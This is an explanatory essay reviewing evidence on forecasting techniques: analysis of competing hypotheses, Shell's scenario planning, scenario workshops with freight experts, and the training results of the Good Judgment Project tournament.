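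The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then scores each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses and adds up only the negative scores. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

This gets people to ask whether the same evidence fits another story, a step that Koehler thought they skip. But the scoring rule can give odd results. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example with five pieces of evidence. Four strongly support the first hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it, so it scores −2. The second hypothesis has almost no support, but only one piece of evidence mildly contradicts it, so it scores −1 and ranks higher. The method also has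 no step for base rates.

Earlier tests had mixed results. In a 2000 military study, a procedure similar to ACH markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without a professional intelligence background. Coulthart nevertheless concluded in 2017 that the evidence for ACH was highly credible. Mandel and colleagues dispute this, noting that earlier studies were small, often lacked proper control groups and almost never measured accuracy.

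One experiment involved 50 UK intelligence analysts who had worked in the job for 14 months on average. Half, chosen at random, received their scheduled training in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then had to use it on a task. The other half did the task using any method they liked and were trained afterwards.

The task was to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. Analysts learned each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. To find the right probabilities, one multiplies each tribe's population share by the chance that a member would have each of the man's characteristics, then rescales the four results to total 100%. (This assumes that the characteristics are independent within each tribe.)

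For instance, the Dengo made up 45% of the population and the Conda 30%, so before considering his characteristics, the man was 1.5 times as likely to be a Dengo as a Conda. Those characteristics were 2.25 times as likely for a Conda as for a Dengo. Dividing 2.25 by 1.5 gives 1.5, so overall he was 1.5 times as likely to be a Conda as a Dengo. With all four tribes included, the probabilities are 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

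| | Own approach | ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 21 points | 26 points |
| Total of the four probabilities | 154% | 177% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each fact was and how useful it really was | 0.17 | 0.68 |

None of the first three differences is statistically reliable. The uncertainty range for the difference in error runs from about 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from ACH in this task, but it doesn't rule out a small one or prove that ACH does harm.

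The one clear difference, shown in the last row, is that analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which facts were useful. Their probabilities were no better, however. Without ACH, analysts who judged the facts well also tended to be more accurate, but among those who used it the two were almost unrelated, perhaps because ACH's scoring rule discards much of what analysts have noticed. An evaluator who looked only at how analysts handled evidence would have concluded that the method worked.

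Both groups also made the error that support theory predicts. When they judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their probabilities added up to nearly 100%. When they judged which of four tribes he came from, the probabilities added up to far more than 100%.

### What correction and averaging added

Mandel and colleagues then tried to improve the answers statistically. They adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them total 100%, which usually means subtracting the same number from each. They also averaged the adjusted answers. The table adds two simple alternatives, calculated from the figures in the task.

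| Set of probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 points |
| The analysts' original answers | 23 points |
| Each analyst's answers, adjusted to total 100% | 15 points |
| Each analyst's answers, divided by their total | 13 points |
| 25% for every tribe | 13 points |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 10 points |
| Average of all 50 analysts' adjusted answers | 9 points |

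Adjusting and averaging analysts' judgments cut the original error by 61%, far more than any plausible benefit from the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the judgments of only two or three analysts.

The achievement looks more modest when compared with simple alternatives. Correcting the totals made individual analysts about as accurate as someone who knew nothing and gave every tribe 25%. Using the tribes' population shares and ignoring the evidence about the man would have been nearly as accurate as the average of 50 trained analysts. This is a strong argument for starting with base rates, though it comes from one puzzle in which the base rates happened to be fairly close to the answer.

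Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers, so a smaller error doesn't prove that the analysts had useful knowledge to combine. Better evidence is that the rankings of the tribes became more accurate with larger groups of analysts but not with larger sets of random numbers.

Normalisation worked better here than it seems to have for Tetlock's foxes, perhaps because, as in Sieck and colleagues' experiment, nobody had written vivid stories about the options. But the task was very artificial. The list of hypotheses was complete, the evidence was reliable and everything already had a number. Real analysts would have to think of the hypotheses themselves. Imagining several futures might help most with that, but the experiment didn't test it. The analysts also worked alone, although Heuer and Pherson intended many of the techniques for groups.

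US intelligence agencies have tried using a classified prediction market to combine analysts' forecasts on real questions into a shared probability. In a 2018 study, Stastny and Lehner found the market substantially more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. The reports rarely gave numbers, so Stastny and Lehner had analysts read them and estimate the probabilities implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* argues that those estimates may partly reflect the readers' own opinions. The same readers' individual forecasts were as accurate as the market's.

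### Do analysts need to be less confident?

The best data on real intelligence forecasts suggest that analysts are not sure enough of their predictions, whereas much of the case for both methods assumes that forecasters are too sure. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and outside experts later determined what had happened.

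The forecasts were very good. About 94% were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.15 on the 0-to-2 scale, while always forecasting the overall base rate would have scored 0.48. But the analysts were underconfident, because likely events happened more often than they predicted and unlikely ones less often.

Mandel and Barnes corrected this by making every forecast more extreme. If f is the original probability, the new one is

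f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

Raising the odds of each forecast to the power of 2.2 leaves 50% unchanged and turns 75% into about 92%. This cut the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2, and would have improved the Brier score from 0.15 to about 0.12. The exponent of 2.2 was chosen because it worked best on these same forecasts, so it would probably help somewhat less on new ones.

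A critic who regularly lowered these analysts' confidence would have made them less accurate. Several vivid scenarios in which a likely event didn't happen could have the same effect.

The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, which are the kinds of questions for which agencies recommend devil's advocacy. They seem to have already been taking the extra care that makes sense when a mistake would be serious. Managers reviewed every forecast, and colleagues and other experts often commented too. Mandel and Barnes suspect that having to defend their judgments to sceptical readers made the analysts cautious.

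*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) reports similar results for 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely", which the researchers converted into numbers. Confirmation bias may also be less of a problem than trainers assume. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites two experiments that found little sign of it in UK analysts.

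The Canadian results have limited application elsewhere, because they come from one unit and many of its questions may have been fairly easy, such as whether either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly, though the results stayed good when Mandel and Barnes included them with partial marks. Mandel and Barnes also left out conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will probably happen if something else happens first. These are the forecasts most like scenarios, and their accuracy remains unknown.

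Tetlock's experts, by contrast, were overconfident. They faced less pressure to justify their forecasts, and researchers analysed the forecasts without naming the forecasters. People who forecast AI could resemble either group. Someone who publishes a bold prediction under their own name may have received little criticism beforehand, while a government team's estimate may have passed through several cautious reviewers.

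Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own record. A team should be equally careful about making its forecasts less extreme. If events it gave a 75% chance have happened about 60% of the time, a critic who lowers its forecasts is likely to help. If they have happened 90% of the time, the team may need someone to argue that its first forecast was too cautious.

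## What does the record of corporate scenario planning show?

In September 1972, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell warned its managers of a coming disruption in oil supplies. Thirteen months later, exporting countries cut production and imposed an embargo. This apparent success made scenario planning famous. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they were using it by 1981.

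### How Shell went from four futures to one

Until the early 1970s, Shell planned with a forecasting system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, described the scenario planning that replaced that system.

Wack first tried scenarios at Shell's French company, where he combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's control of the oil market, into a grid of four futures. Intelligence analysts learn to draw the same grid, and Wack found that it gave managers only obvious and conflicting advice. The first company-wide set, in 1971, had the same problem. Its four scenarios were steady growth, a tripling of producing countries' taxes on oil, a weak world economy, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. They covered a wide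 range and each made sense by itself, but managers didn't know what to do with them.

The planners then studied the producing countries one at a time. To meet expected demand, Saudi Arabia would have had to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985 and would have earned more than it could usefully spend. Iran's reserves would start falling after about five years, so it had good reason to seek higher prices instead of higher output. The planners concluded that no major exporter had both ample oil and enough use for the revenue to want to pump it quickly.

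The September 1972 set had six scenarios in two families. In the A family, a supply disruption came in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement, and the three versions differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with it. In the B family, the world had enough oil. Wack's team didn't believe the B scenarios, but wrote them to show managers what they would have to assume to carry on as usual.

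One B scenario, which the team called "three miracles", required big discoveries in every oil region at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% in each region. If the regions were independent, the chance of success in just three of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. The scenario also required producers to sell all the oil that customers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supplies.

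Shell's planners took the company's existing forecast, listed its assumptions and attacked them, which looks a lot like devil's advocacy. Wack writes that top managers paid attention mainly because the B family of scenarios undermined the future many of them were counting on. The Shell case is therefore poor evidence that imagining several futures works better than criticism, because Shell did both. The weak B scenarios may also have made the A family look stronger, as Windschitl and Chambers' duds did for other alternatives, though in this case the added confidence was justified.

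By 1973 Shell's planners had dropped the B family of scenarios and treated a disruption as certain. They were unsure only about its timing, its size and how people would respond. Their May 1973 report on the threat to the world economy contained a single scenario. So when the crisis came, they had something close to a single forecast, which they had reached by studying producers' interests and ruling out the alternatives.

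### How good was the forecast?

Shell's planners got the direction right, but their timing was off by about two years and they underestimated the price. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), Michael Jefferson, an economist who joined the team in January 1974, reports that the highest scenario in the January 1973 book had oil reaching $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson says he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that the actual rise was in line with this, though he was writing fifty years later and hindsight may have affected his memory. Still, the scenarios were a big improvement on a probabilistic study Shell had produced in January 1971, which apparently didn't allow for a price above $2.75 by 1975.

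It is less clear how much the warning changed Shell's decisions. In the months after the 1972 presentations, Wack found that no more than a third of the company's important decision centres were acting on them. He adds that the events of October 1973 persuaded the remaining doubters. Shell (2013) credits the scenarios with billions of dollars in gains from selling refineries and other installations or not replacing them. But Shell is not a neutral judge of its own methods, and it might have made some of those decisions after the price rise even without the scenarios.

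Historians disagree about whether Shell's scenarios influenced the company. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, describes work by Bretton Fosbrook, who doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's operations and thinks Wack's reputation owes much to later self-promotion. Turnbull accepts part of this but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. Shell's planners weren't the only people who expected shortages, as other companies also warned governments about them. Shell also had an interest in giving its warnings, because it hoped that if its customers used less oil, producing countries would have less power and governments would have less reason to nationalise the industry.

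The scenarios also led to an expensive mistake. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power grew by taking market share from oil, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear company, Gulf General Atomics. It sold its share back in 1981 after deciding that the reactor couldn't be built profitably. Any assessment that credits the scenarios with the refineries Shell avoided should also count this investment against them.

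### The scenarios people remember less well

Jefferson goes through Shell's scenarios decade by decade. The table sets some of them beside what happened.

| Scenarios | What they included | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 1976 | Nuclear power approaching half of electricity by 1990, with a "disappointment" case | Nuclear power never came close to that share worldwide |
| January 1977 | Solar power getting much cheaper but having no major impact before the first few decades of the 2000s | About right |
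| June 1978 | A possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia | The Shah of Iran fell in early 1979 |
| November 1979 (Shell Europe) | A sharp rise in the oil price, then a fall and a modest recovery | Prices followed this pattern over the next seven years |
| 1992, one of two | Solar and other renewable power cheaper than fossil fuels in many places by 2020 | This happened |
| 1998, one of two | The European Union ratifies the Kyoto climate treaty and the United States doesn't | This happened |

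That is a respectable list, but we can't calculate a Brier score for it because the scenarios came without probabilities. When a company publishes two contrasting futures, one of them will often look good later, and readers who remember only that one will overrate the authors. In the other 1998 scenario, the Kyoto treaty worked. A forecaster who had given each scenario a 50% chance would have learned nothing from the pair.

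Events can also fall outside every scenario in a set. In 2008 Shell published two energy scenarios, Scramble and Blueprints, shortly before the financial crisis reached full force. Three years later, Shell's *Signals & Signposts* updated them to account for the crisis and still called them "a credible vision of what may lie ahead", though it is hard to say what would have discredited them.

The Iranian case shows a different problem with the method, which is that a team can write several futures that all share its leaders' bias. Jefferson suspected as early as March 1976 that opposition to the Shah would end in his overthrow, but only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. The possibility reached the official scenarios two years later, as a political accident that might happen in either of two countries. Jefferson calls Wack and the team's other senior planner "incorrigible optimists"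 who were slow to see both the danger in the Middle East and the later collapse in oil prices. His account is one side of an old office disagreement.

Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, report that senior leaders took more ownership of the later scenarios, which had a far deeper impact but were perhaps less farsighted.

Even a perfect record at Shell would be evidence from only one company, which people chose to study because it succeeded. Suppose 380 large companies each write a set of scenarios, and each set has a 5% chance of describing the next big shock by luck. About 19 would then seem to have foreseen it. We would learn little from case studies of those 19 about whether the other 361 had wasted their time.

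### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving scenarios to some people and not others, or by testing the same people before and after. *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments on whether scenarios widen the ranges people give around their forecasts. MBA students chose strategic issues that interested them and forecast related quantities, such as a company's profit margin or market share. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges.

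Schoemaker argues that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People find detailed stories too believable, which is the conjunction fallacy, so a detailed account of an unusual future makes them take it more seriously and widen a range that was too narrow. This could well work, but the two errors may not be the same size. Tetlock's foxes, who already tended to consider alternatives, seem to have found the detailed stories so believable that they overcorrected.

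Schoemaker's result is only about the width of ranges. Wider ranges catch more outcomes but aren't necessarily better forecasts, since a range from zero to infinity catches everything. One standard score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster's range for METR's time horizon is 100 to 300 hours, and scenarios widen it to 50 to 600. If the horizon turns out to be 350 hours, the narrow range scores 200 + 10 × 50 = 700 and the wide one scores 550, so widening helped. If it turns out to be 250 hours, the narrow range scores 200 and the wide one still scores 550, so widening hurt.

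Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*. They had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or none about how something such as Chicago's murder rate or the world's population might change, then forecast it over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one.

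Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Schoemaker had no control group, unlike Kuhn and Sniezek, so his students might have widened their ranges just from thinking about the question for longer, even without scenarios. His MBA students also knew more about their topics.

A third difference may matter more: Schoemaker asked for ranges, while the rise that Kuhn and Sniezek found was in confidence ratings.

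Confidence is how sure people are that a forecast is right, while a range shows how many other values they think possible. Earlier experiments had found that extra information can raise confidence and widen the range at the same time. Someone who reads a fast and a slow scenario for AI may give a wider range for METR's horizon and also feel surer of the forecast, because they have thought about it properly. Kuhn and Sniezek found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty, separately from their confidence.

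Neither result settles whether the forecasts became more accurate. The last of Kuhn and Sniezek's fifty-year forecasts won't come due until the 2040s.

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people who had read one scenario made more extreme forecasts in the direction it pointed, and were more confident, when they had also seen an opposite scenario. Describing a worst case shouldn't make forecasts from the best case more optimistic. When a forecaster fills in a table of AI futures, seeing "stalls" and "accelerates" together may similarly make the forecasts for each too extreme.

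The other is an experiment in which people set production levels, some of them with best-case and worst-case scenarios. Those given scenarios made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They seem to have focused on whichever scenario matched the latest figure and discounted the other, so they treated random movements as real changes. The experiment used only one artificial task, but it did measure accuracy.

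### Three workshops with working experts

Most of these participants were students. At three workshops in the United States, Phadnis and colleagues tested company owners, transport executives, government planners and others who plan freight transport for a living. The agencies that invited them intended to use their advice.

A few days beforehand, each expert judged a list of possible investments, such as ports, railways and highways, over a thirty-year horizon. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. Experts read a brochure about their scenario and watched an invented news broadcast dated November 2037. They discussed what the region would need in that future, then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed any that seemed wasteful. After lunch, the groups presented their scenarios to one another. Experts judged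 the investments a second time after working with their own scenario and a third time after seeing them all.

| Workshop | Measure | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department (343 judgments) | Judgments made with the highest confidence | 158 | 157 |
| Ocean port (285 judgments) | Average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Federal transport agency (351 choices) | Share choosing the least flexible way to invest | 65% | 50% |

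Overall confidence barely changed, though confidence in many individual judgments did. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, report that at the first workshop 51 judgments fell from the highest level of confidence and 50 rose to it. They conclude that scenarios don't necessarily reduce overconfidence. But there was no control group, and people often answer the same question differently on another day. That kind of noise would produce roughly equal numbers of rises and falls, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the scenarios.

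Judgments changed in a clearer pattern after a single scenario. At the port, 47% of all changed judgments became more favourable to the investment, but the figure was 63% among experts whose group had found the investment useful in its scenario. Among those whose group had found it wasteful, 69% of changed judgments became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Scenarios were assigned at random, so two similar experts could have left the morning session with different advice for the same port. This closely resembles explanation bias, even though the experts knew the subject well.

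The pattern is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the experts whose judgments changed had also decided by vote whether an investment counted as useful or wasteful. Some of them may just have stayed consistent with what they had said an hour earlier.

Experts who started out certain changed their judgments less often. At the port, they changed 37% of them after one scenario, compared with 71% for everyone. If they were overconfident, scenarios did least for the people who most needed to reconsider. But part of the gap arises because someone already certain of a "yes" can't become more favourable.

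### Do companies that use scenarios do better?

A survey of companies could capture benefits that a one-day workshop misses. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis published such a study in 2001. According to Phadnis and colleagues, it linked scenario planning with faster growth, higher profitability and a higher return on capital. Phadnis and colleagues also point out that causation may run the other way, because stronger companies may be more likely to plan with scenarios.

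This reverse causation is plausible because scenario planning can be expensive. For the freight workshops, the researchers held a symposium, drafted 12 short scenarios, surveyed people across the industry, and then wrote four full scenarios with brochures and videos. A company struggling to pay its staff won't do that. A third factor may also cause both the planning and the profits. Companies with longer planning horizons use scenarios more, and they may differ from other companies in many ways that affect growth.

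Researchers can partly address this by rating companies' planning first and checking their profits several years later. But early success can still cause both good planning and later success, and this design creates a new problem if some companies disappear before their profits are checked. Suppose 100 companies each bet heavily on one of their scenarios. Forty lose everything, and the other 60 grow by 50%. Another 100 companies don't use scenarios and all grow by 20%. The companies that bet have lost 10% of their combined value, but researchers who survey only the survivors will find that they grew more than twice as fast as the companies without scenarios. This is survivorship bias, and it affects anecdotes even more than surveys, because few failed companies have anyone left to write a case study.

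Recent work suggests that many companies hardly use the scenarios they write. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of climate scenarios at 24 major Australian companies. Many of the companies treated the scenarios as a box-ticking exercise for their public reports. Most gave few details of how they had built them or what they did as a result, and the variety of assumptions let companies pick a flattering future. All 24 would still count as users in a survey that asked only whether companies used scenarios.

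The same article describes how a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote three scenarios in 2005 and 2006 that took account of growing commercial and international space programmes. The centre's leaders rejected them, partly because many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote alternatives closer to what they already believed. Commercial companies now fly people to orbit, so the team was right to take commercial programmes seriously. The centre later adopted one of the rejected ideas, that it should link NASA with commercial and international partners. The study's leader had been a NASA insider for more than three decades, which makes the account more detailed but less independent.

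Chermack and colleagues refer to scenario planning's "proven advantages" for strategy, learning and decisions, but also note that the field has no standard objective criteria for judging the quality of a scenario. That makes it hard to know which companies did the planning well, let alone whether it helped them.

### A good plan can survive a bad probability

Many practitioners would reply that accuracy is the wrong test. A 2013 article in Harvard Business Review states that scenario planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future". It can instead help people find a plan that works in several futures. In the freight workshops, experts looked for investments that were useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none.

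Shell's planners did something similar in 1973. They added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to see how much Shell would regret preparing for it too early. Here is a simplified version for a refinery, with invented profits in millions of dollars:

| Plan | Disruption soon | Disruption in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −100 | 90 |
| Keep a site ready and decide later | −10 | 60 |
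| Drop the project | 0 | 0 |

Regret is the gap between a plan's result in a given future and the best result available in that future. The largest regret is 100 for building now, 90 for dropping the project and 30 for keeping a site ready. Keeping a site ready is never the best choice in hindsight, but it has the smallest maximum regret, and a manager can see this without giving either future a probability.

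If p is the chance that the disruption comes soon, the expected profit is 90 − 190p from building now and 60 − 70p from keeping a site ready. Building now is best only if p is below 25%, and dropping the project is best only if p is above about 86%. In between, the manager should keep the site ready. Forecasts of 40% and 80% therefore lead to the same decision, but if the disruption does come soon, their Brier scores will be 0.72 and 0.08.

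The workshops' best result for scenarios was a shift towards more flexible options. At the federal agency, the least flexible option's share of choices fell by 15 percentage points, while a more flexible option's share rose from 12% to 23%. This result should be read with caution because the questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, and half of the choices still went to the least flexible one. Flexibility also has a price, which in the refinery example is $30 million if the disruption comes late.

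The probability of an event may matter little when preparing for it. Phadnis and colleagues describe a credit union that depended on the energy company Enron. Its managers considered scenarios in which Enron could no longer support the credit union's growth, reduced their dependence on Enron, and survived when it collapsed in 2001. They would have been right to prepare even if they had thought the collapse very unlikely. A government can prepare for capable AI agents in the same way, but anyone answering the METR question has to give a probability, and having a plan that works under both "yes" and "no" doesn't help them choose one.

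## What did forecasting tournaments find about training in scenarios?

A 45-minute lesson on scenarios made people's forecasts of real events more accurate in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. A lesson on probability seems to have helped slightly more. The scenario result is the best evidence that the multiple-scenario method can improve accuracy. It is a little surprising because Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, had earlier found that scenario exercises made some experts' forecasts worse.

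### The first-year experiment

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament, and five university groups took part. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups, which combined three kinds of training with three ways of working: alone, alone but able to see the spread of other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25.

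Participants forecast the answers to questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012, and could update their forecasts until each question closed. Eighty-five questions counted towards the first year's scores.

The scenario lesson taught people to think of new futures, question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and set out plausible best and worst cases. It introduced decision trees, which are diagrams that split the future into branches, and warned against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving probabilities that total more than 100%. The designers based the lesson on training that intelligence agencies already used but had not checked for its effect on accuracy, so the experiment partly tests that training.

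The probability lesson taught people to look for a base rate among similar past events, to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and to extend past trends with care. It also warned against overconfidence, base-rate neglect and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).

Training improved Brier scores overall (F(2, 1586) = 14.29, p < 0.001). Scenario training beat no training (t(1056) = 3.25, p of about 0.001), and probability training beat scenario training (t(1053) = 2.23, p = 0.026). These figures imply differences of about 0.20 and 0.14 standard deviations, respectively. The first difference means that, after 45 minutes of scenario training, the typical person would forecast better than about 58% of people with no training.

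Mellers and colleagues also compared forecasts made at different times, using questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Way of working | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
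| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In a team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In a team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Averaged over the three ways of working, scenario training improved first-week scores by 0.04 but later scores by less than 0.01. Probability training improved them by about 0.06 in the first week and 0.04 after that. Thinking through several futures may help most when a question is new and the news hasn't yet ruled any of them out. That would be encouraging for AI forecasts, which people often make years in advance. But Mellers and colleagues didn't test whether scenario training's benefit really faded, and these averages partly depend on which questions people chose to answer.

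The evidence that probability training works better than scenario training is weaker than the evidence that either works better than no training. The project's researchers later reanalysed the first year using only 384 people who had each forecast more than 30 questions. In this group, scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, with no reliable difference between the two. But each trained group had fewer than 120 people, so this analysis could easily have missed an advantage as small as the one in the full experiment.

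Training also improved calibration (F(2, 1586) = 3.16, p = 0.04) and had a clearer effect on resolution (F(2, 1586) = 18.50, p < 0.001), the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. It therefore did more than make people cautious. But these tests combine the two lessons, so they don't show how much scenario training contributed.

One likely reason this lesson helped, when Tetlock's earlier exercise did harm, is that nobody had to assign probabilities to a long list of detailed futures. People learned to consider more possibilities and then answered an ordinary question, usually with two outcomes. The lesson's warnings about change and totals also covered the mistakes that had hurt Tetlock's experts. The lesson therefore combined scenario thinking with safeguards, and we can't tell from the experiment which helped more.

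### A tournament without a devil's advocate

No group had an assigned critic, so the experiment did not directly test devil's advocacy. The two lessons are also poor stand-ins for the two remedies. Probability training included a warning against confirmation bias, which a devil's advocate is supposed to counter, but it also covered base rates and averaging, either of which could explain its success. The scenario lesson included advice to challenge one's assumptions, which is what a critic does.

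The teams come closest to the case of one criticised forecast, because their members could criticise one another's reasoning. They had extra training in doing this constructively and keeping standards of evidence high. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, describes them sharing news articles, arguing about the evidence and explaining their reasons.

People who could see others' forecasts but not discuss them were more accurate than people who saw only their own (t(1120) = 5.92), so seeing that others disagree helps. Team members were more accurate still (t(1036) = 5.52). Each difference was about a third of a standard deviation, larger than the effect of scenario training.

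It isn't clear how much of the team advantage came from criticism. Members who wrote more comments tended to have lower (better) Brier scores, with correlations of −0.19 in the first year and −0.22 in the second. But a comment could be an objection, a link to a news story or encouragement, and keen forecasters probably comment more and forecast better. Team members also had their own forecasts to defend, so when they objected they were more like Nemeth's sincere dissenters than like someone playing a part.

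Even the trained teams could do badly on a surprise. Forecasters were asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and sensibly went lower as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone because they had followed good advice. The teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44, equivalent to forecasting about 15% throughout, while the untrained people averaged 1.31, equivalent to about 19%.

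### What happened after the lessons merged

In the second year, the project combined the two lessons into one, so it never tested scenario training on its own again. It also randomly reassigned people who had taken the scenario lesson to either the new training or no training. So some of the "untrained" group had already learned about scenarios, which probably made the new training look slightly less effective than it was.

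The combined training improved scores by 12% that year. In the third year, the researchers added a lesson on politics, which covered powerful leaders, international institutions, other political perspectives and "wildcard" events. Trained forecasters did 6% better than untrained ones in the third year and 7% better in the fourth. The smaller gains don't show that the new material did harm, because the questions and many of the forecasters had also changed.

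Data from the fourth year give a rough idea of which parts of the training helped. The researchers asked trained forecasters to tick the principles they had used each time they explained a forecast, and collected 6,714 explanations. Forecasts scored better when their explanations mentioned comparison with similar past events, and worse when they mentioned looking at other perspectives or learning from past mistakes.

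Forecasters chose for themselves which principles to use, so this result is weak evidence against considering other points of view. They probably wrote about past mistakes mostly after making one, so the mistake explains the poor score better than the principle does. They may also have looked for other perspectives mainly when they were struggling. The result for base rates has the same weakness, but it fits the rest of the evidence better.

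Effort may also explain some of the benefit. In the first year, trained people made more forecasts per question, which accounted for part of their advantage. But Mellers and colleagues found that both kinds of training still helped after they adjusted for how often people updated their forecasts and when they began.

### Does training remove bias or noise?

Researchers often call this sort of training "debiasing". Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, tested that description by dividing forecasters' errors into three parts. They illustrate the parts with forecasters who estimate the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin, which is 25%. The last column gives the average Brier score each forecaster would get.

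| Forecaster | Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.375 |
| Also sees the first toss (more information) | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| Sees neither toss and thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | Always 36% | 0.40 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.50 |

The forecaster with more information and the one with noise say 0% and 50% equally often, but only the informed forecaster has a good reason for changing the forecast. Nobody could tell them apart on a single question. Over many questions, only the informed forecaster's changes correlate with the outcomes.

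For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up every signal, past and future, that bears on the outcome. Call this total Z\*. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster sees only some signals, along with irrelevant ones, and forms an impression Z. Then

bias = average of Z − average of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − information

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. If Z\* has a variance of 1, information runs from 0 (knowing nothing) to 1 (knowing everything). The forecast itself is

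Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

where Φ is the function that turns a position on the normal curve into a probability. This assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to yes-or-no questions from all four years, using forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each kind of improvement removed.

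| What people received | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, in a team | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| A team, without training | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| A team, with training | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |

For people working alone, almost 90% of the benefit of training came from reducing noise. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. Satopää and colleagues suggest teamwork may have done so because the project had warned teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously. This result is the tournament's most promising evidence that criticism helps, though team members also shared information and saw one another's forecasts.

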